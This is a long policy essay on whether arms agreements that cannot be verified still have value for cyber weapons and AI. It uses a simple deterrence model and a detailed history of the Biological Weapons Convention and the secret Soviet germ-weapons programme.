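# Whether unverifiable arms agreements still have value for cyber and AI

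## What an unverifiable arms agreement is and how to judge its worth

An arms agreement is a promise between states to limit the making, holding or use of a weapon or military capability. Some are treaties with legal force. Others are political commitments without legal force, such as those made in a joint statement after a summit. The parties to both kinds want to know whether the others are keeping their word, but for some weapons they have little hope of finding out. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. Since 2015 states have also made promises about attacks on computer networks, and more recently about artificial intelligence (AI), and nobody inspects whether they keep those either. Officials and scholars have long disagreed about whether such promises do any good.

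Monitoring is easily confused with verification. It means gathering information about what another state does, with or without its consent, for example from satellite photographs, spies' reports or seismograph traces. Verification means agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, for judging whether a party keeps an agreement. Ifft (2014) points out in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* that this judgment is largely political. Governments decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation and what to do about it.

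An unverifiable agreement is one whose breach could probably stay hidden long enough to matter, either because the parties agreed on no checks or because no checks would work. The usual standard for how long is long enough comes from Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, who testified to the US Senate on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which Washington and Moscow scrapped a whole class of missiles. He asked whether the United States could detect any militarily significant breach in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2008) compares this test with the scale that US intelligence agencies use, on which high confidence means catching 90% of violations, medium confidence 50% and low confidence 10%. A detection rate alone doesn't show whether monitoring meets Nitze's test, because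 monitors may pass it while missing half of all trivial breaches but fail it if they catch every serious breach two years late. Allan Krass, writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded in 1985 that only a standard like Nitze's could keep a verification system workable.

On this definition, an agreement can lack inspectors and still be verifiable. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships but had no verification clause. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past weapons bans by the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests this may have been because navies could watch each other's shipyards. Nor do inspectors guarantee that banned weapons will be found. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. Yet the United States learned only in 1990, from an East German announcement, that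 missiles of a banned type were in East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Even then, it was unclear whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, which forbade it to "possess" the missiles, because Moscow had given them away. Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, described the episode in The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

### How many agreements carry verification

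Arms agreements without checks are common. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts the 128 agreements in a database kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which goes back to 1817, into four levels of oversight. At the top level, an outside body has rights of access and can confirm what a state declares. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, the parties can only raise concerns with each other. The lowest level has no oversight and is the largest, with nearly 40% of all the agreements.

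About a quarter of the agreements include verification. Two other teams using the same database counted 99 separate verification mechanisms, the earliest from 1959. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found them in 31 agreements, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, found them in 33. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. If the counts are compatible, roughly a dozen date from the three decades before 1990. One of the two from the 2010s was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces and expired in February 2026 with no successor.

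Most of these arrangements are not fully independent, because the parties inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues found this in 58 of 61 mechanisms in agreements between two states, and in about half of those in agreements among many states. Verification also varies widely in strength. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on factors such as the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, scored highest at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The team chose the weights, so the decimals mean little, but the ranking is plausible. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, and the politics of the negotiation explained the exceptions better than the danger of the weapon did. The lack of an inspectorate is therefore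 weak evidence that inspection could not have worked, since it often reflects what governments would accept.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant link between how intrusive a treaty's verification is and how many signatories fail to ratify it. There was a faint tendency for treaties with more intrusive verification to have fewer such failures. But the data cover only agreements that states concluded, so they can't show how often demands for inspection prevent an agreement. In early 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never closed the gap, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. The alternatives to an unverifiable agreement therefore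 include a narrower one that states can check and no agreement at all, as well as a verified agreement of the same scope.

### What a pledge can forbid, and what gives a breach away

A pledge may forbid having a capability, using it, or hiding an incident. For example, governments may promise not to stockpile anthrax, not to launch cyberattacks on power grids, or to tell other governments when a dangerous germ escapes from a laboratory. Duties to report incidents resemble confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or an exchange of data, meant to reduce misunderstanding rather than limit weapons.

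A promise not to use a weapon may be partly self-policing in a way that a promise not to possess one is not. A state can secretly keep a forbidden weapon for years with no effect outside the building that holds it, but using the weapon creates a victim with every reason to find out what happened. However, the evidence arrives after the harm, and the victim may not know whom to blame. In cyberspace, a good deal therefore depends on attribution, the work of establishing and stating who carried out an operation. Some uses also leave no outward sign. CNAS notes that if a state broke a promise not to give AI a part in commanding its nuclear forces, an adversary would probably not be able to observe it. A concealed incident comes to light if its effects spread beyond the site. According to Ifft, the Soviet Union's illegal production of anthrax was exposed by a leak that killed people living nearby.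 A near miss that harmed nobody would have stayed secret.

Germs, malicious code and AI models are all hard to inspect for, though the reasons differ somewhat. Each is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses. The same fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and a few cells are enough to restart a culture. Code has almost no physical size. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) argues that nobody can count weapons that their owner can regenerate at will. Programmers can write them almost anywhere, so an inspector would need broad access to a government's networks and would learn how to break into them. Spying on the networks instead is risky, because a state that discovers the intruder cannot tell whether it is checking compliance or preparing an attack.

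Outsiders can verify some facts about AI development but not others. Training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. This requires thousands of specialised chips in one or more large buildings, with power lines and cooling that outsiders can see. They can't see what the chips are being used for. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, the cluster that trains a medical model can also train a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it doesn't have to establish its purpose. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy. The owner can also alter the software after inspectors have left, which is CNAS's main doubt about on-site inspection. Daley considers a check too late to count as a warning if it detects a forbidden training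 run only after somebody has copied the model.

All these cases share a general difficulty that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring has to show enough to assure the other side of compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection. They argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind, and trace it in cases as different as Iraq after the Gulf War and the great powers between the world wars. Where military and civilian work share a building or a network, there may be no level of monitoring that meets both conditions.

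### The two positions

Defenders of unverifiable pledges argue that a violator can never be sure the cheating will stay hidden. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a verification handbook from UNIDIR, a United Nations institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, makes this point about imperfect inspections, and the risk of defectors and leaks creates the same uncertainty. The pledge also builds a norm, a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, and over time a stigma, a disgrace attached to a weapon or act that makes states deny it and avoid it. A government that wants the weapon anyway must hide the work from its own people and find officials willing to break the country's word. CNAS cites the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on gas warfare, neither of which had formal verification, to show that arms control can succeed without it. It also finds that whether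 an agreement was legally binding made little or no difference to whether it held. A pledge may even affect states that never joined it. Wan and colleagues hold that after the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed, using these weapons harmed a state's reputation in a way it had not before. Refusing a pledge because nobody can verify it usually means having no agreement, which leaves every state free to arm openly.

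Sceptics reply that such a pledge binds only those who would have behaved anyway. They expect a democracy with a free press and public budget debates to give the weapon up, while a closed dictatorship can keep it. Norman Podhoretz, attacking Ronald Reagan's plans for missile treaties, predicted "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side", a line that Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014) quotes as typical of the sceptics. They also argue that the honest side's restraint makes a secret stock more valuable, which increases the temptation to cheat. The ban can then create false assurance, unfounded confidence that the other side is complying, which leads a state to lower its guard. DeSutter gave the clearest official version of this argument in The Foreign Service Journal, where she said that people who wrongly believe a treaty has removed a threat are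 unlikely to develop the tools that might actually reduce it. She was mainly criticising what she called "feel-good verification", inspections with almost no chance of finding anything, but a bare promise that people take at face value would mislead them in the same way. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* listed the nuclear test ban among failures such as the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty in which states renounced war.

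The historical successes are weaker evidence for unverifiable agreements than their defenders would like. CNAS concedes that many successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, which armies might have neglected even without a ban. It also says that in wartime, fear of reprisal restrained armies more than fear of disgrace did. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could answer in kind, and Bashar al-Assad gassed Syrians who had no means of retaliating. Reprisal is possible only when the violation is visible, and nearly all of these agreements are promises about use. They therefore provide rather little evidence about whether a promise not to possess a weapon would hold if possession could be kept secret.

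### When a state keeps a promise it could break in secret

A small model helps to show where the two sides part. Take a state that has promised to forgo a capability and is thinking of building it secretly. Let G be the gain from secret cheating, p the chance of exposure, C the cost of exposure, and N the internal cost of breaking a promise, which falls on the state even if no foreigner ever finds out. The state keeps its promise when

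p × C + N > G

With p = 0.2, C = 50 and N = 5, in arbitrary units, the left side comes to 15. The state cheats if G = 20 and complies if G = 10. Inspection that raises p to 0.6 lifts the total to 35, and the state complies in both cases. Even with p at 0.2, a state facing a gain of 20 would comply if C rose above 75 or N rose above 10. Defenders of unverifiable pledges are in effect relying on C and N to be large enough.

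There is usually some chance of exposure, even without working inspections. Ifft lists three secret programmes that came to light. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, Iraq's defeat in war opened its facilities to inspectors, and the anthrax leak exposed the Soviet programme. Defence planners could not have relied on the timing of any of these events. Exposure is also more likely when cheating requires repeated success, as nuclear testing does, than when it only requires keeping a vial in a freezer or a file on a disk. According to the Arms Control Association, a state hiding a nuclear test would have to manage six things at once, from trapping the radioactive gas to fooling nearby seismographs. If it had a 90% chance of managing each, it would get away with one test about half the time (0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53) and with three tests only 15% of the time.

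How much a state loses when it is caught cheating (C) depends on how other governments respond, and they often respond weakly. Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspected state. UNIDIR and VERTIC accept that no verification system can do much to deter a state that does not mind being caught. Verification without consequences can therefore be worth less than an unverified promise that other states take seriously. If C falls to 10, even inspection with p = 0.6 yields a total of only 11, less than the uninspected pledge yielded with C at 50.

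N is the hardest of the four to observe. *Signed but Not Sealed* describes signing an agreement as an easy way to send a signal to foreigners, and ratifying it as slower and harder because groups at home have to accept the agreement as legitimate. N is probably close to zero when leaders have only signed at a summit, and larger once parliament has passed a law. Ifft wants states to criminalize whatever a treaty forbids, partly so that scientists know they are breaking the law and citizens report violations. That would raise both N and p.

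G can change too, which is the sceptics' best point. If the honest side's restraint raises the value of a secret arsenal from 10 to 20, the pledge itself has caused the violation. Yet some states arm chiefly because they fear that a rival is doing so, and for them a pledge they half believe lowers G. Which effect is larger depends on the rival and the weapon, and the inequality cannot be used to determine it.

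### What the pledge is worth to the honest party

A government that intends to keep its word faces a different calculation. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Without a pledge, the rival arms with probability 0.8 and does harm of 50 if it arms, so the expected loss is 40. A pledge lowers the probability to 0.6, but the honest government loses 5 by forgoing capability. Its total expected loss is then 35 if it stays prepared, or 65 if it relaxes and the harm doubles. The last row adds an inspected agreement, which lowers the probability to 0.3 but adds a further loss of 5 from secrets the inspectors learn.

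| Situation (invented figures) | Chance the rival arms | Harm if it does | Cost to the honest party | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0.8 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Pledge without checks, still prepared | 0.6 | 50 | 5 | 35 |
| Pledge without checks, guard lowered | 0.6 | 100 | 5 | 65 |
| Inspected agreement, still prepared | 0.3 | 50 | 10 | 25 |

The honest party does not know its rival's G in the earlier inequality, so it has to estimate probabilities. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival would gain something by arming, a 60% chance that the gain exceeds 15 and a 30% chance that it exceeds 35. A pledge without checks, with its total of 15, then stops rivals who would gain up to 15, and inspection also stops those who would gain between 15 and 35. Neither stops the most worrying rivals, who would gain more than 35.

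The pledge's value depends on three things: how much it changes the rival's conduct, how much one loses through one's own restraint, and whether one stays prepared. If restraint brings a loss of 5 and preparedness is maintained, the pledge only has to reduce the probability that the rival arms to below 0.7 to be better than no pledge. If the loss from restraint is 10, a pledge that reduces the probability to 0.6 has no advantage. This is a problem for pledges about any technology that armed forces think will win the next war, and CNAS reports that many think this of AI. The result is most sensitive to preparedness. At a probability of 0.6, the pledge becomes worse than nothing if the harm rises from 50 to a little over 58, an increase of about a sixth. If the harm doubles, the pledge is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability to below 0.35. Complacency can also remove the benefit of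 an inspected agreement. If the harm doubles, the loss in the last row of the table rises from 25 to 40, the same as with no agreement.

A fair assessment compares cheating under the agreement with what the rival would do without one. According to the Arms Control Association, a US National Academy of Sciences panel made this comparison for the nuclear test ban in 2002. It found that the worst case without a ban, in which sophisticated weapons spread much more widely, threatened the United States far more than the worst case of secret testing under one. The same method can be applied to biological weapons, cyber weapons and AI, but the panel's conclusion may not hold for them. The panel relied on seismographs to keep secret tests small, and an unverifiable agreement has no similar limit on cheating.

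Whether a state lowers its guard is partly its own choice. Even for agreements with inspectors, UNIDIR and VERTIC advise governments to keep other defences in place in case deterrence fails. DeSutter, though sceptical, did not rule out unverifiable agreements. She wrote in The Foreign Service Journal that if effective verification is out of reach, it is best to say so, and that the United States can still go ahead if it judges the agreement to be in its interest. Her example was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved although American officials had rated its verifiability as low throughout the negotiations.

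## The biological weapons ban agreed without inspection and secretly broken, 1925–1992

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the wartime use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". It provides for no inspectors and lets its parties make and keep these weapons. In November 1969, the US Interdepartmental Political-Military Group counted 84 parties in *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969). Of these, 39 had reserved the right to use the weapons against states outside the protocol, or against any state that used them first, so in practice the protocol banned only first use. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975.

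Several governments used gas anyway. The officials listed Italy in Abyssinia in 1935–36, Japan in China from 1939 to 1942 and Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s. They also wrote, wrongly, that no state was known to have used biological weapons in modern times. When Soviet forces overran Japan's germ warfare headquarters in Manchuria in 1945, they learned that a Japanese army unit had repeatedly contaminated water sources on the Soviet border in the late 1930s (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Because disease also breaks out naturally, the victims of a germ attack may not realise that anyone has attacked them. Without inspectors, a broken promise not to use germs is therefore somewhat harder to detect than a broken promise not to use gas.

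The Soviet Union joined the protocol in 1928. That same year its Revolutionary Military Council secretly ordered work on biological weapons, which the protocol did not forbid. Ten years later Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that the country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs on an aggressor's own soil. According to Zilinskas, the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion because it wanted foreigners to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons. So the weapons already carried a stigma, but it led the Soviet Union to hide them rather than give them up.

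By 1960 much of the debate about disarmament concerned how to catch cheats. In "After Detection—What?", published in Foreign Affairs in 1961, Fred Iklé, an American strategist then at the RAND Corporation, argued that this was only half the problem, because a government tempted to cheat also considers what the other side will do if it finds out. The injured government has to admit that its treaty has failed, convince its public and its allies, perhaps with ambiguous or secret evidence, and then carry out a response. Democracies may find reasons to delay, and Iklé did not expect world opinion to punish the violator for them. His argument applies to treaties with or without inspection. Italy's gas attacks were widely known, yet Mussolini faced few consequences. Iklé was head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975.

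### Giving up the weapon before there was a treaty

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. He ordered the destruction of the American stocks and confined the programme to defensive research. In February 1970 he did the same for toxins, the poisons that living organisms make.

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) uses declassified papers to trace the decision to a review that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird requested in April 1969. Laird expected criticism of the programme to grow. The Vietnam War had already made the public hostile, and there had been accidents in testing and transport. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies that described the weapons as very risky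 and not very useful. The president's scientific advisers recommended destroying the stocks. Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

The military case for keeping the weapons was not strong. Germs take time to incubate, so they are of little use to a commander who wants quick results, and nobody could be certain how far they would spread. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, the arsenal had only eight aircraft spray devices, no missiles and no large stock of dry agent. Supporters replied that the weapons might deter others, and that tests had shown the agents could be controlled in anything short of a strategic attack. They also warned that rebuilding production from scratch would take two to three years. Saving money was a minor consideration,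 since the whole programme cost $36.4 million a year.

Nixon gave up biological weapons without knowing whether the Soviet Union had a comparable arsenal or what it would keep. US intelligence agencies knew much less about Soviet germ weapons than about Soviet gas, though they agreed that the Soviet Union had everything it needed to develop germ weapons.

He did not secure full compliance even at home. The CIA kept a small stock that, by Wampler's account, included smallpox and 100 grams of anthrax. An American diplomat who vouched for his country's compliance in 1972 would have been wrong without knowing it. But within six years, in 1975, a Senate committee exposed the stock and questioned the agency about it in public, which nobody in Moscow could have done to the Soviet military.

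### Why officials accepted a ban they could not check

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group set out the arguments for and against the draft. It noted that there would be no on-site verification and that the United States could not detect violations by its own means. Accepting an unverifiable ban would also make it harder for the United States to refuse one in other areas, and would remove options it might want later. The group's argument in favour was that if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway, the treaty would make it no less safe and might inhibit others. The group did not list among its objections the danger that Americans would come to trust the treaty and neglect their defences.

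After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the objection that a ban would take away American options no longer applied. By the spring of 1971, all the agencies supported a ban without inspection. In *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, his advice to Nixon on the talks that spring, Kissinger explained that inspection would have to be extraordinarily intrusive to work, for Americans as well as Soviets, and that the weapons were of doubtful use anyway. The agencies considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

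This argument makes better sense as a claim about what the United States had to give up than as a claim about detection, since the only available system can still be inadequate. The United States had already given up the weapon, so a treaty that restrained even a few other states was a gain. Kissinger made this point too, writing that it was in the American interest to bind others to a policy the country had adopted alone. In terms of the previous section's model, the honest party gave up almost nothing by making the pledge.

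Chemical weapons, which the armed forces valued more, are a useful comparison. In August 1972 the *Review of US Position*, drafted by American officials, favoured a ban on making and transferring lethal chemicals even though it called the ban "essentially non-verifiable". It noted that Congress and the budget were already holding back American production, and that the treaty would put similar limits on Moscow. The treaty would also leave existing American stocks alone for at least a decade. An unverifiable ban again appealed to officials when it required little that their own side was not already doing. Kissinger was less easily satisfied this time. Next to that option in a staff paper he wrote "How could we monitor?", according to *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the documents by the State Department's Office of the Historian.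 States did not agree on a chemical weapons ban until the 1990s, and that ban included inspections.

### From the British draft to the agreed text

The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. In September 1969 it proposed a ban on chemical and biological weapons together, under which each state would police itself. On 30 March 1971 it instead put forward a draft on biological weapons alone. Guhin, in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, a note to Kissinger that day, thought Moscow was counting on the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) records that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts on 5 August 1971. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March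 1975, after the US Senate had approved it unanimously.

| | British draft, 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids research aimed at making weapons | Yes | No |
| Forbids production and possession | Yes | Yes |
| Forbids use | Yes, in any circumstances | Only by implication, with a statement of purpose in the preamble |
| Provides for on-site verification | No | No |
| Means of dealing with suspicions | Complaints, with UN investigation | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council |

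The table differs from a well-known account on one point, whether the British draft provided for on-site verification. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told a committee of Congress that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted the draft's ban on research and its on-site verification. They did delete the ban on research, but the officials of 1969 and Kissinger in 1971 wrote that the draft contained no on-site verification. It did come with a draft Security Council resolution and a procedure for investigating complaints. The final text is weaker on this, because it leaves the Council to decide whether to investigate at all, and Leitenberg may have had this change in mind.

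The missing ban on use mattered less than the missing ban on research. Kissinger considered a ban on use unnecessary, because a state without the weapons cannot use them. But without a ban on research, a laboratory could study how to make a germ deadlier and claim to be working on a vaccine, and the dispute would then be about when research had become development. A research ban would have been at least as hard to check as the rest of the treaty, but it would have made such work illegal from the start.

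Under Article I, the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents in war. Whether an agent is banned therefore depends on its purpose, and the article sets no numerical limit on how much a party may hold.

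Article V obliges the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems that arise, either directly or through the United Nations. Article VI allows a party that believes another is in breach to complain to the Security Council, with whatever evidence it has, and all parties must cooperate if the Council decides to investigate. The treaty's three depositaries, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, each held a veto there and could stop a complaint against themselves from going further, so the negotiators had left Iklé's question of what to do after detecting a violation almost unanswered.

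### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet programme was in poor shape in the late 1960s. By Zilinskas's account, most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and Soviet biology had not recovered from the decades in which the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppressed genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, later said that the military command considered closing it.

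Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious young biochemist with access to Leonid Brezhnev, helped revive it. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the country needed new genetic engineering techniques for biological weapons. Several colleagues thought he had little interest in the weapons themselves and wanted money for modern biology. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would not fund ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas warns that the line may be apocryphal. Ovchinnikov's ally in the General Staff was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the germ weapons programme since the 1950s.

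Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the very end of 1971. Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme with him, says only that the government decided between 1969 and 1971. He also mentions a top-secret 1971 decree that ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the work. The Soviet papers from that time are still secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat scientists, who were not cleared to learn how their leaders made such decisions, so the motives for the expansion are less certain than the dates.

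Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the expanded programme, run by Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were kept on standby to produce agents if war approached. Together they could have begun making thousands of tons within a year of an order. These plants would have been difficult for inspectors to deal with, because a plant on standby contains little that is illegal until production starts.

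By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but its stocks still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. Medium bombers were to release the agents from spray tanks or in bomblets. The bombers could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence for the germ-carrying intercontinental missile that others had reported. The likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe. The program was still a militarily significant breach, and it went unproven for more than 14 years after the treaty took effect, so the treaty plainly fails Nitze's test.

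### Did the treaty invite the breach?

The Soviet programme began in 1928, so the treaty cannot have prompted it, but the treaty's sceptics can point to the programme's expansion. If Leitenberg's date is right, Soviet leaders approved the expansion after their diplomats had agreed a text with the Americans in August 1971 and before they signed the treaty in April 1972. Whoever approved both the expansion and the treaty knew, or could easily have known, that the new programme would soon be illegal. A secret monopoly on germ weapons would have suited Brezhnev's policy well. According to one report, he told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and would keep up their massive military programmes in the meantime.

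The Soviets may not have believed they were getting a monopoly. Zilinskas reports that all the weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings at which KGB officers told them that the Americans were still making germ weapons. Some thought this a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the American programme was closed, but they did not necessarily pass this on, and military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons. When the Soviet health minister visited the former American laboratories in August 1972, he complained that he had been given only a superficial tour. A more thorough tour might not have helped, because the Soviets suspected that the work had moved to universities and private companies, and touring an empty army laboratory could not disprove that.

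The United States had encouraged such suspicions. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. It had therefore been running while Ovchinnikov was making his case.

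Whether the deception made a difference is disputed, even within the work of the same historians. The 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, as summarised in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, treats it as "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former officials and scientists, and he noted that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme and that the Central Committee papers he obtained do not mention the deception. Those papers are weak evidence, because they date from 1986 to 1992, some fifteen years after the decision. It seems safest to say that the deception gave useful material to people who already wanted the programme. Zilinskas cites an archive index that refers to an August 1967 decree,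 in which the Soviet leadership had already ordered preparations to match what it took to be a successful American effort.

Wampler suggests another American contribution, the revelation that the CIA had kept its own stock. The revelation may well have confirmed Soviet suspicions, but it came in 1975, too late to explain a decision made by 1971.

Because Nixon had already renounced germ weapons, the United States would have been without them after 1972 even if there had been no treaty, and Moscow could still have had its monopoly. The treaty did make an American return to the field less likely, which may have raised the value of cheating a little. On the other hand, Zilinskas thinks Washington's judgment that the weapons lacked military usefulness may have strengthened the Soviet officers who wanted to get rid of theirs. Those officers lost the argument to a scientist with friends in the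 Politburo and a general who had spent decades on the subject. The two men's case rested on genetic engineering and the fear of falling behind, and did not depend on the treaty. On this evidence, the treaty probably did not cause the Soviet expansion, though it failed to prevent it.

### Did it lull the West?

As described earlier, Paula DeSutter argued that a treaty leaves people undefended if they wrongly trust it. If the biological weapons ban did this, Western defences and intelligence should have got worse after 1972 because of it.

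American defences against biological attack were already poor before the treaty. In 1969 the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that the United States had no system for detecting a biological attack, and none in prospect. It also had no effective protection against a large attack or one with several agents. As far as the group knew, nobody else had solved these problems either. The Pentagon had already cut biological research from a peak of $39 million in 1964 to about $30 million. The group agreed that the country should put more emphasis on defence whatever it decided about weapons. Article I of the treaty permits such protective work.

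The record on intelligence is similar. FAS quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgement that what the United States knew about Soviet activity was "relatively thin" before 1972, "meager and often of dubious value" from 1970 to 1979, and a little better in the 1980s. They add that an unknown number of CIA reports remain classified. Intelligence did not improve after the treaty while the Soviet programme was growing into the largest in history, though nothing here shows that it collapsed. One might have expected a government that took its doubts about verification seriously to look harder after signing.

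The Americans also lost experts and laboratories. The weapons laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland became a cancer research centre, but this followed from Nixon's order and was under way before the treaty took effect. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons therefore explains much of what might otherwise be blamed on the treaty lulling the Americans into complacency.

In a 1987 chapter called "Lulling and Stimulating Effects of Arms Control", the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones found little support for the wider claim that agreements with Moscow generally led Americans to neglect their defences. Sometimes they had the opposite effect, because presidents won the support of the armed forces by promising new programmes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, accepted the partial test ban of 1963 on condition that the country kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. This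 is reassuring about nuclear weapons, but it may not apply to biological ones, because such bargains depend on an armed service that wants something in exchange, and in 1972 biological defence probably had few backers of that kind. If agreements do cause neglect, one would expect it to affect defences against weapons that generals care little about.

The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is a test of whether the treaty gave false assurance. Spores escaped from a military plant, drifted over parts of the city and six villages beyond, and killed at least 66 people. In 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation under Article V. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and for years some Western scientists found this plausible. So some people were falsely reassured, but the American government was suspicious enough to complain, and during the 1980s the Reagan administration spent more on biological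 defence while remaining in the treaty. The outbreak also had little effect on the Soviet programme. According to Zilinskas, the military closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

The West was already badly prepared for biological attack in 1969, and it remained so in the 1970s. The treaty may have made this neglect easier to accept, but there is no good evidence that it caused the neglect.

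### What the protesters gained from the treaty

The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main Soviet weapons laboratories and defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates his defection to late October and Zilinskas to March, but the later date fits better with the joint American and British protest of March 1990. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it.

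The same papers show that officials had been discussing the programme since November 1986. They proposed to destroy the stocks and keep everything else, but apparently did not start destroying the stocks until late 1989. Fear of discovery may explain the proposal, since destroying the stocks would have removed the most incriminating evidence while leaving the plants ready to make more.

Without the convention, the protesters would have had a much weaker case. The Geneva Protocol let Moscow possess any number of germ weapons, so they could only have asked it to give up something legal. The convention allowed them to demand that it stop, and Gorbachev had to deny the facts because he could not defend them. Illegality also had drawbacks inside the Soviet system. Zilinskas writes that the programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to break international law, and that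 probably only a handful of people in the General Staff knew of it. In a large set of interviews with Soviet strategic planners, the word "biological" never appears. Armies find it hard to plan or train with weapons that their planners do not know about, and a state can't threaten anybody with an arsenal it denies having. The treaty may therefore have made the weapons less useful even though it did not stop their production.

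The treaty gave the protesting governments no right to inspect Soviet sites, and they did not take the matter to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. They raised it in private, at a time when they also needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and other arms treaties. Iklé had predicted this sort of reluctance. Gorbachev was losing control of his country and depended increasingly on hardliners, while his military lied to him about the programme. Leitenberg considers this the weakest period of his rule, and Gorbachev might not have been able to close the programme if he had tried.

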